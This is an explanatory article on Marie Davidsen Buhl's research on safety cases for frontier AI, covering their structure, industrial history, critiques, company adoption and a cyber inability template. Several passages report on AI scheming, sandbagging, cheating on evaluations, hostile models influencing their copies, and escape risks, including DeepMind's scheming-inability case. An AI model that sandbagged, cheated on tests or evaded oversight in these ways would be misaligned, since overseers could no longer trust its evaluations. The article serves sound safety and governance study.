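# Marie Davidsen Buhl on safety cases for frontier AI

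## What a safety case is and what other industries have learned from it

Marie Davidsen Buhl is an AI governance researcher who works on safety cases, which are written arguments that a particular system is safe enough to use. The nuclear power and offshore oil industries have long used them. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Buhl has an Oxford degree in politics, philosophy and economics and previously looked for ways entrepreneurs could tackle the risks of emerging technology. As a research scholar at GovAI, Buhl worked on risk management and on the regulation of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. Buhl later moved to the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose staff page lists Buhl as a research scientist. Buhl wrote their main paper on safety cases in 2024 with four GovAI colleagues.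 Two worked examples followed, one on cyber abilities and one on a training method called debate.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) takes this definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard and identifies four components of a safety case. The scope sets which system the case covers, who can use it and how, and which later changes would require a new case. The objectives define "safe enough", often as a maximum probability of some level of harm. The arguments break the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence is the observable facts that support those claims, such as test results, mathematical models, expert judgements and records of company procedures.

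The developer has the burden of proof, because the system is presumed unsafe until someone has argued convincingly that it is safe. The developer writes the case, and a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it. The case then goes to a decision-maker, such as a board considering a release or a regulator considering a licence. In some industries the regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision.

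AI companies already publish safety frameworks, which look similar to safety cases but are company-wide policies for assessing and reducing risks. A framework applies to all of a developer's frontier systems, whereas a safety case concerns one. A developer can build the case on the framework by arguing that a model stays below the framework's capability thresholds, but must then also defend the thresholds and explain why a system just below them is safe enough to release in the planned way. A checklist is weaker than a safety case because a developer can follow every listed practice and still end up with an unsafe system. A collection of test results is also incomplete without an explanation of why these tests and scores are enough.

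Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, and one common notation for this is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). The top claim might be that the system poses no unacceptable risk where it will be used. Engineers break this into subclaims, and those into further subclaims, until each is small enough to rest on a piece of evidence. In CAE, an "argument" is the justification for a single link, such as the reason a piece of evidence supports a claim. A reviewer has to check that the subclaims imply the claim above them and that the evidence is good enough for the claims at the bottom. Passing both checks doesn't make the top claim certain. As Buhl and colleagues note, evidence supplies some reason to believe a claim, but a defeater (a fact that undercuts the claim or its evidence) can override that reason.

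### An illustration with numbers

The 2024 paper sketches a safety case for an imaginary AI assistant. The scope describes a network with a trillion parameters, which the developer trained on web text with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and then tuned with human feedback to be helpful, harmless and honest. Anyone with a free online account can use it, and an AI monitor passes suspected breaches of the usage policy to a member of staff. Because people find ways to get more out of a model after its release, the scope also allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), and for further training with more than 10% of the original computation. Once improvements exceed this margin, the developer has to prepare a new case.

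The objective defines risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million (10⁻⁷) chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. To show that the risk is lower, the developer argues that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried (an inability argument). The developer breaks this claim into a set of capability red lines and argues that the model crosses none of them.

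The evidence begins with a report on how the developer identified the risks, and with the results of consulting experts on where the red lines should be. It then includes capability tests and a report from outside red-teamers, who probe the system for failures. The last item is a forecast of how much later enhancements could improve the model's abilities.

The weak point is the link between the red lines and the rate of 10⁻⁷ a year. A system would have to run for about 30 million years without such an event before its record alone gave 95% confidence that the true rate was lower. The case therefore depends on the claim that models below the red lines carry less risk than that, and none of the listed evidence gives a probability that small. Buhl and colleagues expect early cases to set looser, qualitative objectives or to use capability thresholds as stand-ins for risk, and direct measures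 of risk to come later. They do not claim that a case like their sketch would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

Inability is one of four kinds of argument that the paper takes from Joshua Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). In a control argument, the developer relies on measures that would prevent the system from causing serious harm even if it were capable of it. In a trustworthiness argument, which Buhl's later work calls an alignment argument, the developer claims that the system could cause the harm but reliably won't. In a deference argument, the developer relies on other AI systems' assessments of the system. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues thought that only inability arguments had reasonably established methods behind them. They also thought that these arguments would stop working as systems became more capable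 and crossed the red lines, and that developers would then have to use less tested kinds of argument when more was at stake.

### The record elsewhere

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date their formal introduction to 1965, and the consultancy Risktec, in its history *Regulatory reform*, connects them with the Nuclear Installations Act of that year. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, trace the practice to the 1950s.

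In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance traditionally meant following fixed design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s turned opinion against this approach, because the rules gave companies little reason to think through the safety of a whole system. The chemical accidents at Flixborough in 1974 and Seveso in 1976 led to European legislation on major hazards, which spread safety cases to other plants. In July 1988, the Piper Alpha disaster destroyed a North Sea oil platform and killed 167 people. Regulations made in 1992 required a safety case for every offshore installation in British waters, and after November 1995 operators could not lawfully run an installation unless the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), had accepted its safety case. Railways came under a similar regime. The Ministry of Defence requires safety cases for all the equipment it acquires,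 and developers of autonomous vehicles use them too, often to show that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

The term "safety case" is older than the practice of setting out the argument explicitly in a diagram. Habli and colleagues credit that practice to researchers at the University of York and the firm Adelard, who in the 1990s drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of informal reasoning. CAE and its main rival, Goal Structuring Notation, both date from that period.

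Even after half a century, it is hard to establish whether safety cases improve safety. The offshore regulator, HSE, made an early attempt in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Researchers from Aberdeen University surveyed senior managers at 21 companies, who mostly supported the new regime, though many found it bureaucratic. Workers said they felt more confident about safety. HSE also reported evidence of a substantial reduction in risk, and compliance costs of £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

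These favourable results are weak evidence, because the risk figures came from a limited number of the safety cases themselves and the regulator was evaluating its own regime. The regulations were also not the only cause. Nine of the 21 companies acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, while ten of the other twelve named the public inquiry into Piper Alpha as the main influence.

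The evidence for safety cases was still poor in 2021. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety case methods themselves, found very little research on whether the money and effort spent on them would do more good elsewhere. The main study they could cite relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. Practitioners are often positive, but Habli and colleagues point out that, at worst, this shows only that writing safety cases gives engineers a good impression of them. They add that hardly any safety practice has better evidence behind it, so it is more useful to ask where a safety case regime works better than the alternatives. Buhl and colleagues report the same gap in the evidence and the same favourable opinion among practitioners.

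Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases may do harm even ignoring their cost. She worries about confirmation bias, since a team whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. Habli and colleagues accept this criticism as credible, though they think some others rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development.

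### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, a danger that went back to design decisions decades earlier. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence firm QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case had been undermined from the start by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the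 passage.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) described the failures of the Nimrod safety case. It left 40% of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the fatal one. None of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped write it, and very few knew it existed. The final sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session.

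Haddon-Cave's wider complaint was that military safety cases had produced "paper safety". Outside consultants wrote them at great length and argued that an aircraft was safe when they should have been asking what might make it unsafe. He also warned that an argument diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy if the top box already states that the system is safe, and that a large, complicated diagram gives false comfort. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases. Even so, Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when used properly and wanted the Ministry to keep them.

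Buhl and colleagues conclude from this history that a capable reviewer is essential, because error and confirmation bias may otherwise seriously affect a safety case. They suspect this is even more true for frontier AI, because the technology is so new that more depends on the reviewer's judgement. They advise decision-makers to be wary of relying on safety cases until reviewers have the capacity to judge them.

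The Nimrod history supports this, especially the word "capable", since the project had an independent adviser and the fatal hazard still got through. But review was only part of what went wrong. Of the twelve general shortcomings that Haddon-Cave listed, one concerns audits, while several others concern who writes the case and for what purpose. Even a good reviewer will struggle to supply knowledge that its writers never collected from the people who run the system.

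### What AI researchers borrowed

Buhl and colleagues, like Clymer and colleagues, support their proposal partly by pointing to the use of safety cases in other industries. Feakins and colleagues, who work at York, where much of the method originated, reply that this argument works only if AI researchers adopt those industries' techniques as well as the term "safety case". They think AI researchers have mostly adopted the term without the techniques.

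In the tradition Feakins and colleagues describe, engineers begin the safety case with the first design decisions, use it to shape them, and maintain it until the system is decommissioned. Much of the AI literature concentrates on the point of deployment, when a finished model is judged safe because tests found nothing alarming. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where an aircraft is safe because of careful engineering choices throughout its development, and its not crashing in testing is a small part of the argument. Equivalent choices for AI might include changing the training data to limit what a model learns about chemical or biological weapons, or thinking hard before adopting an architecture whose reasoning humans cannot read.

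Defence practice fits their description. Under the MOD's *Safety Cases During the Project Life Cycle* (2011), project teams record safety requirements in an outline safety case at the concept stage, when they have little technical data. Ibrahim Habli co-wrote both York papers. In 2021 he rejected the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development, and in 2026 he and his co-authors complained that AI researchers have come close to doing that.

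This objection is harder to make against Buhl, and Feakins and colleagues concede that the 2024 paper briefly discusses steps across a system's life. The paper calls the safety case a living document. It says developers should sketch the argument while they are still designing and training the model, and use the sketch to find gaps and choose safeguards, such as data filtering. After release, they should check the case's claims against experience. For instance, if the case gives a success rate for a technique that makes the model refuse harmful requests, they should track the actual rate. They should also revise the case at regular intervals or when something prompts it, such as a new jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards). The paper also makes recommendations for an earlier stage, when developers are planning a training run. The method it describes is very close to what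 Feakins and colleagues want.

The objection applies more strongly to the rest of the paper. Buhl and colleagues use deployment as their main example throughout, and the safety case for the imaginary assistant contains almost no evidence about design. The case describes the training process under scope, as part of describing the system, but no step in the argument depends on which training method the developer chose.

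This may not matter much for an inability argument, since a model can lack a dangerous ability however carelessly it was developed. It matters a lot for a trustworthiness argument, where the developer has to explain why a system that could do harm will not. Buhl and colleagues warn that future systems may change their behaviour to pass tests. A developer facing that problem needs evidence from the training process, and can hardly start collecting it just before release.

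Feakins and colleagues at York make a weaker criticism of "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues had suggested that reviewers consider a risk case alongside the developer's safety case. Buhl and colleagues take up the suggestion and propose that a third party write the risk case to reduce confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues object that industry authorities, including the Ministry of Defence, reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. They criticize only Clymer's paper on this point, but the objections would apply to Buhl's too.

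Haddon-Cave recommended that safety cases be renamed "risk cases", to keep attention on managing risk, and defined a risk case as reasonable confirmation that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. The Ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, as he noted in a public statement, *Nimrod Review* (2009). The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, an audit of the regulator that the Ministry set up after the review, lists the new name among the four it refused. The Ministry thought renaming safety cases would add confusion and said it would achieve the intent without doing so. It accepted his definition for military aviation but kept the old name. Haddon-Cave's recommendations on risk cases did not include a second document by a hostile author, so the Ministry's refusal is weak evidence about whether one would help the reviewers of an AI system.

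## Why Buhl wants developers and regulators to use safety cases

Despite the thin evidence from other industries, Buhl and colleagues conclude that safety cases would be worthwhile for the highest-risk AI systems, both inside companies and in government regulation. They argue first that a company building such systems should be able to explain to everyone else why it thinks they are safe enough. In 2024, AI systems could already help with cyberattacks and showed early signs of deception. Later systems might help people make biological weapons, or become hard to control.

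That duty doesn't by itself favour safety cases, since a company could also explain itself by publishing its test results or a report on the risks it has found. Buhl and colleagues therefore need further premises about what happens when people write an argument down, how fast the technology changes, who has the expertise, and who can afford the work.

### Writing the argument down

Buhl and colleagues argue that when a developer writes out its reasoning, other people can find faulty inferences and missing tests. They can also see which conclusions fail when the facts change, for instance when a safeguard stops working. People who disagree can find out whether they are disputing a test result or what follows from it. Executives without a technical background can learn whether the system is safe and under what conditions.

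A company's senior management would use the safety case to decide whether to start a training run or release a model. Engineers could use drafts to identify missing safeguards, and the company could show the finished case to customers and governments to earn their trust. Aerospace companies and developers of autonomous vehicles already use safety cases in all these ways.

Joshua Clymer, whose 2024 paper supplied the four kinds of argument, also expects most of the value to come from clearer thinking. Clymer gives the example of a fault too rare to show up in testing but common enough to appear once millions of people use the model. A model might occasionally turn hostile and then pass the reasoning that persuaded it to its other copies. Trying to argue that this wouldn't happen led Clymer to think that developers may need to run a mixture of models that don't share the same faults. This is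 only one researcher's experience, but Buhl and colleagues expect explicit arguments to expose gaps of this kind.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expects the opposite effect. In *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases*, Greenblatt argues that researchers who have to write a case for safety will start thinking like advocates. The company would make this worse, because it would probably go ahead even if the case was weak and would want the document to make it look responsible. Greenblatt would rather companies published risk reports, which would collect the important evidence about current and near-future risk, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff, and dangers that the company can't rule out. A report wouldn't have to state how high the risk is. Outsiders with no financial stake would review it and comment on anything the company had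 removed. Greenblatt accepts that staff writing a risk report would also be under pressure to play down their concerns.

Buhl and colleagues take bias seriously, but they mostly deal with it at the review stage. To counter it, they want different parts of a company to write, review and stress-test the case, and they propose the third-party risk case. Their ideal reviewer can also access the model and demand information, and so could run some tests the developer left out. Greenblatt is partly worried about an earlier stage, when staff whose task is to show safety may not look for signs of danger, and the 2024 paper has no remedy for that.

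Safety cases and risk reports are compatible, and Greenblatt suggests that a developer could put a safety case inside its risk report for others to criticize. The disagreement is about which should be the main focus. The best argument for the safety case appears in Greenblatt's own post, which says that companies can avoid looking for bad news, so evidence will be scarce. Scarce evidence is a reason to stop if the developer has to prove safety, but it seems like permission to continue if critics have to prove danger. Greenblatt agrees that developers should have the burden of proof, but doubts that a failed or shoddy safety case would alarm anyone enough to act.

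### Safety cases or specific rules

A government could require developers to submit safety cases without taking the power to block a release. Officials would learn how the leading companies manage risk, and could use that knowledge to write rules for less advanced systems. A regulator with more power could use safety cases to enforce a legal duty to manage risk. It might have to approve the case before granting a licence, as nuclear regulators do, or it might use the case afterwards to judge whether a developer had been negligent.

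The main alternative to safety cases is a set of specific rules, such as a list of compulsory tests or training techniques. Buhl and colleagues think this approach suits frontier AI poorly, because experts have little confidence about which measures reduce the risk enough, and governments are slow to change rules. A premature rule could commit the whole industry to a useless test, and a developer that had passed the test would have no legal reason to do better. With a safety case, the regulator sets the outcome, and the developer chooses the methods and is responsible for finding ones that work, including methods invented after the law took effect. Buhl and colleagues consider this efficient, because developers know more about their systems than regulators do and know it sooner.

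Buhl and her co-authors accept that safety cases are worse than rules in some ways. Anyone can read a public rule and see whether a company has followed it, whereas a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the regulator had judged it properly, although the regulator could help by publishing its guidance and the reasons for its decisions. Enforcement would be less consistent because it would depend on the reviewer's judgement. Developers would usually pay more to comply and be less certain of their legal position.

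Buhl and colleagues are unsure whether rules or safety cases are easier to abuse. Rules have loopholes, and industry can lobby the people who write them. Subjective reviews of safety cases will sometimes let a bad case through, and reviewers with wide discretion can do companies favours. Regulators who never have to work out what good practice is may also learn less and depend on industry to tell them. This is a serious problem for the premise about expertise, because the further developers are ahead of the regulator, the more sense it makes to let them choose the methods, but the harder it is for the regulator to tell whether they chose well. Buhl and colleagues suggest funding salaries high enough to attract experts from industry and bringing in outside organisations, which would reduce the gap in expertise but not eliminate it.

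Buhl and colleagues argue that few companies would have to comply and that those companies could afford the cost. Frontier development takes so much money, computing power and expertise that only a handful of developers do it, though they aren't sure this will last. They add that a company that already manages its risks well would mostly be paying for documentation, and that templates could make this cheaper. Whether the cost is justified depends on how dangerous the systems are. Because experts disagree about that, Buhl and colleagues say only that high risk is possible.

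Clymer thinks Americans have good reason not to want AI safety cases like those in the nuclear industry, which can run to hundreds of pages and which regulators review slowly. The term "safety case" also reminds American politicians of European regulation, so Clymer would talk about "risk assessments" in the United States instead. Clymer agrees with Greenblatt that, in the near term, it is better to ask for risk reports. Buhl and colleagues wrote with the United States in mind as well as the UK and the EU. They answer the objection about expense, but they don't explain how to persuade American legislators to accept the delay.

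Their own proposal mixes specific rules with safety cases. Regulators could write rules for well-understood risks and make some safeguards compulsory for everyone. They would ask for safety cases at the frontier, study them to find out which practices work, and turn those practices into rules for later systems with similar abilities. For example, a test that one leading developer devised for its newest model might become a legal requirement for any company that built a comparable model two years later. Only the most advanced developers would then have to write an argument from scratch.

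This would spare smaller companies much of the expense. But it would mean applying lessons from one system to others with different designs and users, even though a safety case is valid only for a particular system and setting. Regulators would have to check that a practice still worked under the new conditions before making it a rule.

### When nobody can write an adequate case

Buhl and colleagues say developers and regulators need methods they can agree on and a shared standard for an adequate case. Regulators also need a secure place to keep the documents and reviewers with enough expertise and time. Third parties should be able to supply evidence, answer specific questions or review a whole case, although companies needn't wait for this before they start. Buhl and colleagues say using safety cases may be inadvisable if nobody addresses these needs.

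They still want developers to start now, because people will learn how to write safety cases by writing them. Decision-makers should treat the early ones as experiments and not rely on them. A new review body could spend its first years giving advice and gain the power to make decisions later.

Practice in writing safety cases won't make a dangerous system safe, however. Buhl and colleagues admit that researchers don't know how to show that a model with seriously dangerous abilities is safe, and that finding out may take scientific breakthroughs. They still favor using safety cases in decisions now, and argue that a developer shouldn't deploy a system if nobody can produce an adequate case for it. They consider whether a system might be safe for reasons nobody can write down, but find it hard to imagine a real example. They therefore recommend that developers promise not to deploy future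 generations of AI until a safety case has passed internal review.

This account of what companies ought to do is consistent, but Greenblatt doubts that they will follow it. If a company builds an AI that outperforms top human experts within about four years, Greenblatt puts the chance that it could make a rigorous safety case at less than 20%. "Rigorous" here might mean showing that the company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe is below 0.25%. The company would have to protect the model from the most capable state hackers and rule out that the model was scheming, or secretly working against its developers. Greenblatt doesn't expect any company to hold back voluntarily because it can't make such a case, and thinks that a relatively responsible company often shouldn't, since it could use its AI to reduce the danger from less careful rivals. That last view directly contradicts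 Buhl's 2024 paper, in which the lack of an adequate case is enough to rule out deployment.

Buck Shlegeris, also at Redwood Research, thinks AI safety researchers spend too much time planning for a world with plenty of political will. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris writes that people discussing safety cases usually have in mind a developer that wants less than a 1% chance of its AI systems escaping in their first year of use. Shlegeris expects developers to be in much more of a hurry, and imagines a company where only ten employees take the risk of misaligned AI seriously. Those employees might have 3% of the computing power, and their colleagues would abandon any safety measure that got in the way of their work. The ten would have far more use for safeguards that need little computing power and don't disrupt their colleagues' work than for a standard their employer would ignore.

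The 2024 paper doesn't say what a company should do if it can't make a safety case for its system and a competitor releases a similar one anyway. Regulation is the obvious solution because it would bind the competitor too, but it requires political will that Clymer and Shlegeris think is missing.

### What companies and governments have done since

Safety cases have gained support since 2024, at least in writing. Feakins and colleagues note that they appear in leading developers' safety policies and in two international documents, the Singapore Consensus on research priorities and the International AI Safety Report. UK AISI has a research programme on them. In *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (2025), Benjamin Hilton, Buhl, Tomek Korbak and Geoffrey Irving argue that safety cases can help companies keep the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which 16 companies promised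 to publish safety frameworks.

An accompanying post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, describes a more adversarial review process. The writer sends the case to a red team, which either returns it with criticisms or passes it to the decision-maker, who can also send it back. The post also gives examples of everyday use. If a new jailbreak appeared on social media, for example, the company's incident team could check the safety case to see whether existing safeguards accounted for it.

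The same post concedes that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases". The condition about agreed methods was still unmet, because researchers hadn't settled how to word the top claim, which notation to use, how to measure confidence in an argument, or how far test results apply outside the test.

Google DeepMind came closest to adopting Buhl's recommendation. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in February that it would write a safety case when a model reached one of its critical capability levels, the points at which it expects a model to pose severe risks without extra safeguards. A corporate governance body would review the case, and the model would go on general release only if that body approved. In September, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company had extended these reviews to large internal rollouts. But the reviewers could all be insiders. On its frontier safety page,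 DeepMind promises to involve outsiders only "where required or appropriate". Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, still relied on internal judgement with little external accountability, according to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

Anthropic has moved towards risk reports. Its earlier policy required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model reached a certain level of skill at AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that level but said such judgments were becoming hard to make with confidence. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk and rewrote the policy two weeks later.

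The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its industry-wide recommendations are very close to Buhl's position. Under these, developers of dangerous systems should make a "strong argument" that those systems won't cause catastrophe, and third parties should ideally decide which arguments are good enough. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own, because pausing while less careful developers carried on might make the world less safe. It does commit to publishing risk reports, which go further than Greenblatt's minimum because they assess the overall level of risk and explain whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it.

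This is good evidence for Greenblatt's prediction about how companies behave under competition, although Anthropic says it hasn't yet had to choose between pausing and falling behind. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite welcomed the end of requirements that they thought had distorted the company's safety work. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from Buhl's former employer GovAI, was more cautious. It welcomed the added transparency and preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company wouldn't keep, but warned that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself and that competitors might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

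OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework, according to *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*. In early 2025 the Preparedness Framework required the company to reduce risks to set levels before deploying a model or developing it further, but it contained no specific commitment to rigorous safety cases.

### A published case and its reviewers

No developer appears to have published a safety case that covers all the severe risks of a frontier system. The closest is a 2025 argument by Google DeepMind researchers that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming. They argue that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause such harm, and would need at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. Their tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks these abilities. It solved two of five stealth challenges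 and two of eleven situational awareness challenges, according to its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined this argument from outside the company. They praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish it, but couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on a release or meant it only as research. The safety case also didn't define "severe harm" or make clear whether "internal deployment" meant use by DeepMind's own staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

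The reviewers also disputed the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, which DeepMind uses to argue that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. They cite a faulty July 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without anyone having to hide anything. Their other main example, a 2012 software error at the trading firm Knight Capital, is weaker because it cost about $460 million, less than the $1 billion the reviewers had set as the financial threshold for severe harm.

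Barrett and colleagues found that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model does badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the dangerous abilities in real use. DeepMind hadn't shown that the model was performing as well as it could on the tests.

The review supports Buhl's view that an explicit argument helps people find gaps. Outsiders found a missing definition and a doubtful premise because DeepMind had set out its reasoning. But six people spent about four person-months on a single round of criticism, with little help from the company, using a strict method that one of them had helped to develop. A company that releases a new model every few months would need a much faster process.

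Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to be as independent as possible and to have expertise, time, access to the model and the power to obtain information. Outside reviewers gained some of this in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described similar plans for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

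These reviewers still examine an account of the risks, as in Greenblatt's proposal. Greenblatt would go further and ideally have an independent team write the report from inside the company, with an employee's access. In Buhl's process, the reviewer instead judges an argument for safety against an agreed standard, and the verdict informs a decision about whether to go ahead.

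## Arguing that a model lacks dangerous abilities: the cyber template

Buhl's first worked example is an inability argument about cyberattacks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model adds no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the skills to help an attacker. Arthur Goemans of GovAI led the work, and Buhl was the second of seven authors from GovAI and UK AISI.

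They chose cyberattacks because the near-term danger was fairly well established and researchers had already studied which attackers might use AI against which targets. They chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood reason to expect a model won't do something, and because developers were already relying on it. UK AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* explains that anyone who calls a system safe because of its scores on tests of dangerous skills is making an inability argument, whether or not they write it down.

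The cyber template's objective is only that there is "no unacceptable cyber risk", whereas the imaginary assistant in Buhl's other 2024 paper had a numerical risk limit of 10⁻⁷ a year. Goemans and colleagues avoided a number because nobody could reliably connect test results to one, and a figure would have suggested more rigour than the method had. They admit that a limit in words leaves a lot of room for interpretation, and they let others decide how much risk is acceptable given a system's benefits.

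### From cyber risk to one kind of attacker

Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use well-understood techniques that people have already seen, and novel ones, which would use AI in ways nobody yet knows. A developer can list the conventional attacks and test whether the model helps with them, but it can't write tests for attacks nobody has thought of, so it relies on watching for those after release.

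For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each combining an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. Attackers fall into seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. In the paper's example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows little about cybersecurity, wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. One tier up is the "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience or is a less skilled hacker for hire. Both have up to $1,000 and several weeks, so they differ in skill. The developer has to show that the model can't raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level.

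Goemans and colleagues ask developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, which involve the least sophisticated abilities, rather than every combination of attacker, harm and target. If a model can't turn an amateur into an apprentice, it probably can't help a professional with something harder.

This shortcut works only if models find the same things hard as people do, and often they don't. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that AI easily completes some tasks that humans find hard and struggles with others that humans do quickly. A model might be little use to an amateur and still save an expert weeks of work on one specialised step. The template also counts only help that moves an attacker up a tier. It therefore misses an apprentice who stays at that tier but attacks a hundred times as many targets, and a system that attacks without a human.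 Goemans and colleagues leave both problems to later research.

### From the attacker to a test score

A developer can't have an amateur attack a real power station as a test, so it uses proxy tasks, whose results stand in for the real-world ability. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. These are easy to grade because the model either finds the string or doesn't. One set of exercises covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them. To set the pass mark, the developer estimates how non-experts and apprentices would score with only internet search, ideally by testing people at both levels.

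The developer can then measure the model's performance in several ways. In a human uplift experiment, volunteers attempt the tasks with the model's help, which is informative but expensive and hard to do well. In an automated test, the model attempts the tasks itself, alone or with hints from a tester. Automated tests matter because a technically skilled attacker could achieve more by building an agent than by chatting with the model. The paper traces the argument for an automated test with human oversight down to the final evidence, a result such as a score no higher than the apprentice's.

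A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability unless the testers drew out the model's full ability, a process researchers call elicitation. The effort required depends on the attacker. An amateur will use a model with little modification, while a state can use its own data to train the model further. At the most demanding standard, testers refine the prompts, give the model tools, and fine-tune it on examples of successful attempts. They stop when the remaining failures seem to reflect real limits in the model's ability and more work brings little improvement. Independent reviewers then check the records, including transcripts of individual runs.

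### Where the argument can fail

A company that wants to release a model has a reason to choose tasks the model does badly on. Goemans and colleagues list this as a defeater and recommend outside validation of the tasks. The pass mark may be wrong too, because volunteers in a study don't have a real attacker's motives or constraints. Goemans and colleagues concede that the lack of reliable data from human experiments makes an inability case less credible.

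Weak elicitation is a practical problem even for government testers. In its regular tests of short cyber tasks, UK AISI gives models 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task, and says this limit understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that UK AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. In simulations of longer attacks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and still thought that more would have improved the results.

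Goemans and colleagues propose leaving a margin for error by setting conservative pass marks. The margin has to be large. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview couldn't complete "Cooling Tower", one of UK AISI's simulated attacks. By May, a newer version of the model had completed it in three of ten attempts.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this, and that it mattered less in a safety case about human misuse. Models have since become better at recognising tests. The template's main defence is fine-tuning on correct solutions, which should make it hard for a model to keep hiding its ability. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that this could fail if the examples are poorly suited to the model. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found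 cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which could make a model look more skilled than it is. Scores may therefore be too low or too high.

Several steps depend on the claim that a list is complete, and some of these claims have no evidence. Goemans and colleagues assume that poor effort and sandbagging are the only important sources of weak elicitation. They similarly assume that the choice of tasks and the pass marks are the only things they need to check about the proxy tasks. They call this kind of uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases.

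They also take it as logically true that conventional and novel attacks cover every possibility, because the two are opposites. But their definitions leave a gap. A technique that a government has developed and kept secret isn't one that people understand and observe, and it needn't involve a speculative use of AI. The authors do mention secret methods elsewhere, as a reason a developer's list of risk models may be incomplete.

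Feakins and colleagues at York object to how the template handles novel attacks. The template cites monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline as evidence that the system "poses no risk" of such attacks, but gives no argument connecting this evidence to the claim.

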